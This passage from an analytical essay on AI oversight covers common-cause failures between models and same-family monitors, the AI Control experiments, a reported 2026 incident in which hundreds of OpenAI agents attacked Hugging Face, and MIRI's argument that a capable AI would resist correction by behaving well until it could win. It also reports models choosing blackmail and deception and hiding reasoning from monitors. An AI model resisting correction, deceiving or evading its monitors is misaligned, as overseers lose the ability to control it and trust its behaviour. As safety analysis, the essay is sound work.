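According to the same post, people can deal with the problem as it emerges, because it would develop slowly and AI could help. But their capacity to respond may shrink in the meantime. Suppose the problem grows by 10 percent a year, and institutions initially reduce it by 15 percent a year, but that rate falls by one percentage point each year as they lose expertise. After five years, the problem is at its smallest, about 88 percent of its original size, but institutions can no longer reduce it faster than it grows. It returns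 to its original size after ten years and is 2.7 times as large after 20.

The post's last main argument is that gradual disempowerment seems most plausible if AI is slightly misaligned, and that this condition may not last. AI systems good enough to help with alignment research could make their successors better, and those successors would then do more useful research. Systems that are bad enough would make no progress or would sabotage the work. The post describes these as two basins of attraction. If this is right, what happens to the institutions depends on which basin the models start in, so model behaviour still comes first.

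Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that theories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that opposes it, because they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious resistance. People act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, voters who expect to lose their jobs to AI may demand restrictions while they still have the power to get them.

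Jedlička does not find this entirely reassuring. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause a break in the social order, which he calls a social singularity. His objection shows that a correcting loop probably exists, but not that it is strong or quick enough. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some resistance, but argue that companies and governments will be increasingly able to overcome it.

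Evidence on how AI affects people's judgement is only beginning to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's view of reality or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to do so. Deferring to the AI did not count by itself, since taking good advice can leave a person better informed. The low rate among individual users is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about institutions, since the planning ministry could drop its hearings without misleading any user.

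### AI's share of the developers' own work

AI companies are among the first institutions to hand much of their work to AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people wrote up to a fifth of that code, they still wrote up to 1.6 times as much as in 2024. But if they also had to check all of it in the same working hours, they had an eighth as much time per line.

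Anthropic also said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

All these figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has checked them independently. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* while preparing to sell shares to the public, and used the occasion to call for an industry-wide pause. High figures make the company's warning more urgent and also make its product look better.

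The amount of code probably overstates how much faster the research has become. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two claims are compatible. If writing code takes a share f of the time a project needs and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

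1 / (1 − f + f/8)

If coding used to take half of a project's time, the whole project now goes about 1.8 times as fast. It takes less than half as long only if coding used to take more than 57 percent of the time. Experiments still have to run, and people still have to decide which ones to run.

AI also helps judge AI. Shen and colleagues, for example, had a panel of models grade the ethics of other models' business proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the panel's scores for single agents and organisations differed by 0.43, while the human raters' scores differed by 0.34. Only the human ratings gave anyone reason to suspect that the AI graders exaggerated the difference.

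### When safeguards fail together

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had several emergency diesel generators so that one could take over if another failed, but in 2011 a single tsunami disabled all but one of them.

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together

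0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 percent of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that also disables the other. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.1 percent and coincidence only 0.008 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, about 11 times as high as it would be if the failures were independent.

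| Safeguards, each failing 1% of the time | No shared causes | A tenth of failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.01% | 0.108% | 0.503% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.100% | 0.500% |

If the shared cause also disables the third safeguard, adding it reduces the risk very little. With only two safeguards, halving β reduces the risk from 0.108 percent to about 0.059 percent. Halving each safeguard's failure rate instead reduces it slightly more, to about 0.052 percent, so improving the individual safeguards is still worthwhile.

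Independence is hard to achieve even when people work separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to the same specification, then ran every version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

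Two models from one family have much more in common than two programmers, because they may share their training data, their training methods and much of their code. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of cases, and a monitor from the same family misses 1 percent of harmful actions in an ordinary test. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, the monitor misses about 10.8 percent of this model's harmful actions, so m in the formula for lasting errors is nearly 11 times the rate measured in the test.

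Research on language models suggests the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. An AI company that uses its best model to check its best model may therefore have a growing β.

A monitor could also let harmful work through on purpose. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs and assumed that it might try to hide a deliberate flaw in them. They tested GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, as a monitor, and also a second copy of GPT-4 with precautions against collusion between the copies. A company that chooses a weaker monitor over a copy of the model gets one that is less likely to share the model's aims, but also less able to analyse the model's work. *Institutional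 AI* warns that more capable agents can learn to deceive less capable ones.

Shared causes also concentrate failures into fewer, larger incidents. The formula for accumulated risk in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* assumes that actions fail independently under given conditions. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If a shared cause makes them all fail together or not at all, that chance falls to 0.1 percent, but any failure involves all 1,000. Both cases average one failure a day, but staff who could easily handle one a day might see none for years and then face 1,000 at once.

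The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real case for examining which layer failed and which responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, so both the models' behaviour and OpenAI's containment measures failed on a large scale. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

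The agents clearly did not fail independently. If each had had an independent 1 percent chance of joining in, about 12 would have done so. A separate company that had its own reasons to look for intruders responded first, and OpenAI's pauses in training came later.

### An AI that nobody can correct

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks no institution could keep control of a sufficiently capable misaligned AI. Großmann quotes its position that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment.

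*Institutional AI* argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of π would benefit from gathering resources and removing anyone who might switch it off. A capable agent would also know that open resistance is foolish while people can still stop it, so it would behave well until it could win. By then, the institutions could no longer correct it.

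The usual methods of learning from failure would not work on an agent like this. If a fault appears at random in 1 percent of tests, the chance of missing it in 1,000 tests is about 0.004 percent. But a model that misbehaves only when it correctly predicts that nobody can stop it would pass every test. Großmann cites research finding that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it, and that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. Most of control theory assumes that the system being controlled cannot mislead its sensors, as a furnace cannot mislead a thermometer.

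How far this applies to real systems is disputed. *Institutional AI* reports that models in simulated companies have chosen blackmail and deception when these seemed useful. But it cites a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in current systems, perhaps because those systems were not yet sophisticated enough. The Hugging Face attack, which METR called a "misalignment incident", shows that many agents can knowingly act outside their task, but not that they had a long-term plan to escape human control.

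MIRI's conclusion also relies on institutions. Stopping AI development everywhere would require governments to agree, detect secret projects and enforce the ban for as long as the research took. A governing system that could do all this would be very capable, at least until someone built the AI that MIRI fears. MIRI's view is therefore compatible with much work on institutions, but that work has to succeed before such an AI exists. Großmann objects that MIRI treats alignment as a problem researchers can solve once, after which development can safely resume, even though people's values and the uses of AI will keep changing.

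### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a model property, and they extended that argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change industry because factories had to reorganise around it. On their view, a model's abilities affect the world only after people have built products with it, adopted those products and changed the way they work. At each stage, managers, customers, courts and regulators can refuse or set conditions.

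Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A model may be able to run a bank, but it doesn't run one until somebody puts it in charge. A sensible bank would first try it on less important work, so systems that fail at small tasks would rarely get big ones. They expect people to keep control through many ordinary methods, including audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs, and they want governments to concentrate on resilience.

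MIRI would reply that a deceptive AI would also perform well on small tasks. The two sides disagree about whether a record of good behaviour is evidence of trustworthiness. A long record on varied tasks is good evidence if the system has ordinary faults, but very weak evidence if it can recognise which tasks matter.

Anthropic's figures partly support both sides. Claude's share of the company's code rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about 15 months, much faster than electrification. However, a hospital or a court would probably take longer to adopt AI, because software companies can test code quickly and Anthropic sells the tool it adopted. Anthropic's research was not yet twice as fast, which is consistent with other stages of the work still holding it back.

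The normal-technology view is weaker where a developer uses AI internally. A company can let a model write code or check other models without waiting for customers to buy it or regulators to approve it. An agent being tested can also do harm outside the company before anyone has adopted the agent, as Hugging Face found.

### What evidence would help

Researchers could give the same monitors and staff to a series of increasingly capable models and measure how much deliberate sabotage they miss. Suppose four successive models misbehave in 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percent of cases, and the overseers miss 2, 5, 12 and 30 percent of that misbehaviour. Uncaught misbehaviour then rises from 0.02 to almost 0.04 percent of all cases, although the last model misbehaves an eighth as often as the first. This trend would support MIRI's view, because oversight would be getting less effective even as the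 models seemed to behave better. If cheap, simple monitors still caught most of the sabotage by much stronger models, the normal-technology view would look more plausible.

It would also gain support if institutions reduced the harm from unchanged models, or if hospitals and banks withdrew AI from important work when it failed. The benefits agency that depends too heavily on its system to switch it off would be evidence against it and for the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A public record of how often human challenges change AI-supported decisions might reveal such drift early, though a falling rate could also mean that the decisions had improved.

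Neither dispute is likely to end soon. MIRI's central claim is about an AI far more capable than its overseers, and tests on weaker AIs may not carry over to it. On the normal-technology view, serious failures will come with warnings, but both sides would expect a period without a catastrophe until an AI that capable exists.

### Keeping the layers apart

Some measures are useful on either view because they reduce the share of failures that models and their overseers have in common. The most obvious is buying the monitor from a different supplier, though this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger, more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different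 companies had built them. A monitor that isn't a language model may be more independent. In the market experiment with enforced penalties, for instance, a program with fixed rules imposed the fines.

Human reviewers can also provide independence, though they make more mistakes. If a model does something harmful in 1 percent of cases and a human reviewer misses 10 percent of those cases for reasons unrelated to the model's failure, harm gets through in 0.1 percent of cases. This is slightly better than the 0.108 percent for the monitor from the same family, which missed only 1 percent of harmful actions in ordinary tests. A reviewer who relies on an AI summary of each case loses much of this advantage.

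*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* proposes reserving irreversible decisions for people, but predicts that competition will weaken this rule because review takes time and money. Someone who reviews 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. With 2,000 decisions, they have about 14 seconds for each, so their veto is a formality, although they remain legally responsible. Limiting the number of decisions per reviewer would protect the veto better than merely requiring a signature.

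Outside auditors can look for what a company has reasons to overlook, if they have access to its records and the company can't dismiss them for reporting bad news. They should avoid using the company's own model to do the audit, because that would reintroduce the shared cause. Hugging Face had the independence an auditor needs, although it was not an auditor.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and practice in switching over. The benefits agency could make its payments by hand one day a month. These drills would cost money, but they would keep D at around $5 million instead of $50 million, so the agency could still afford to switch the system off.
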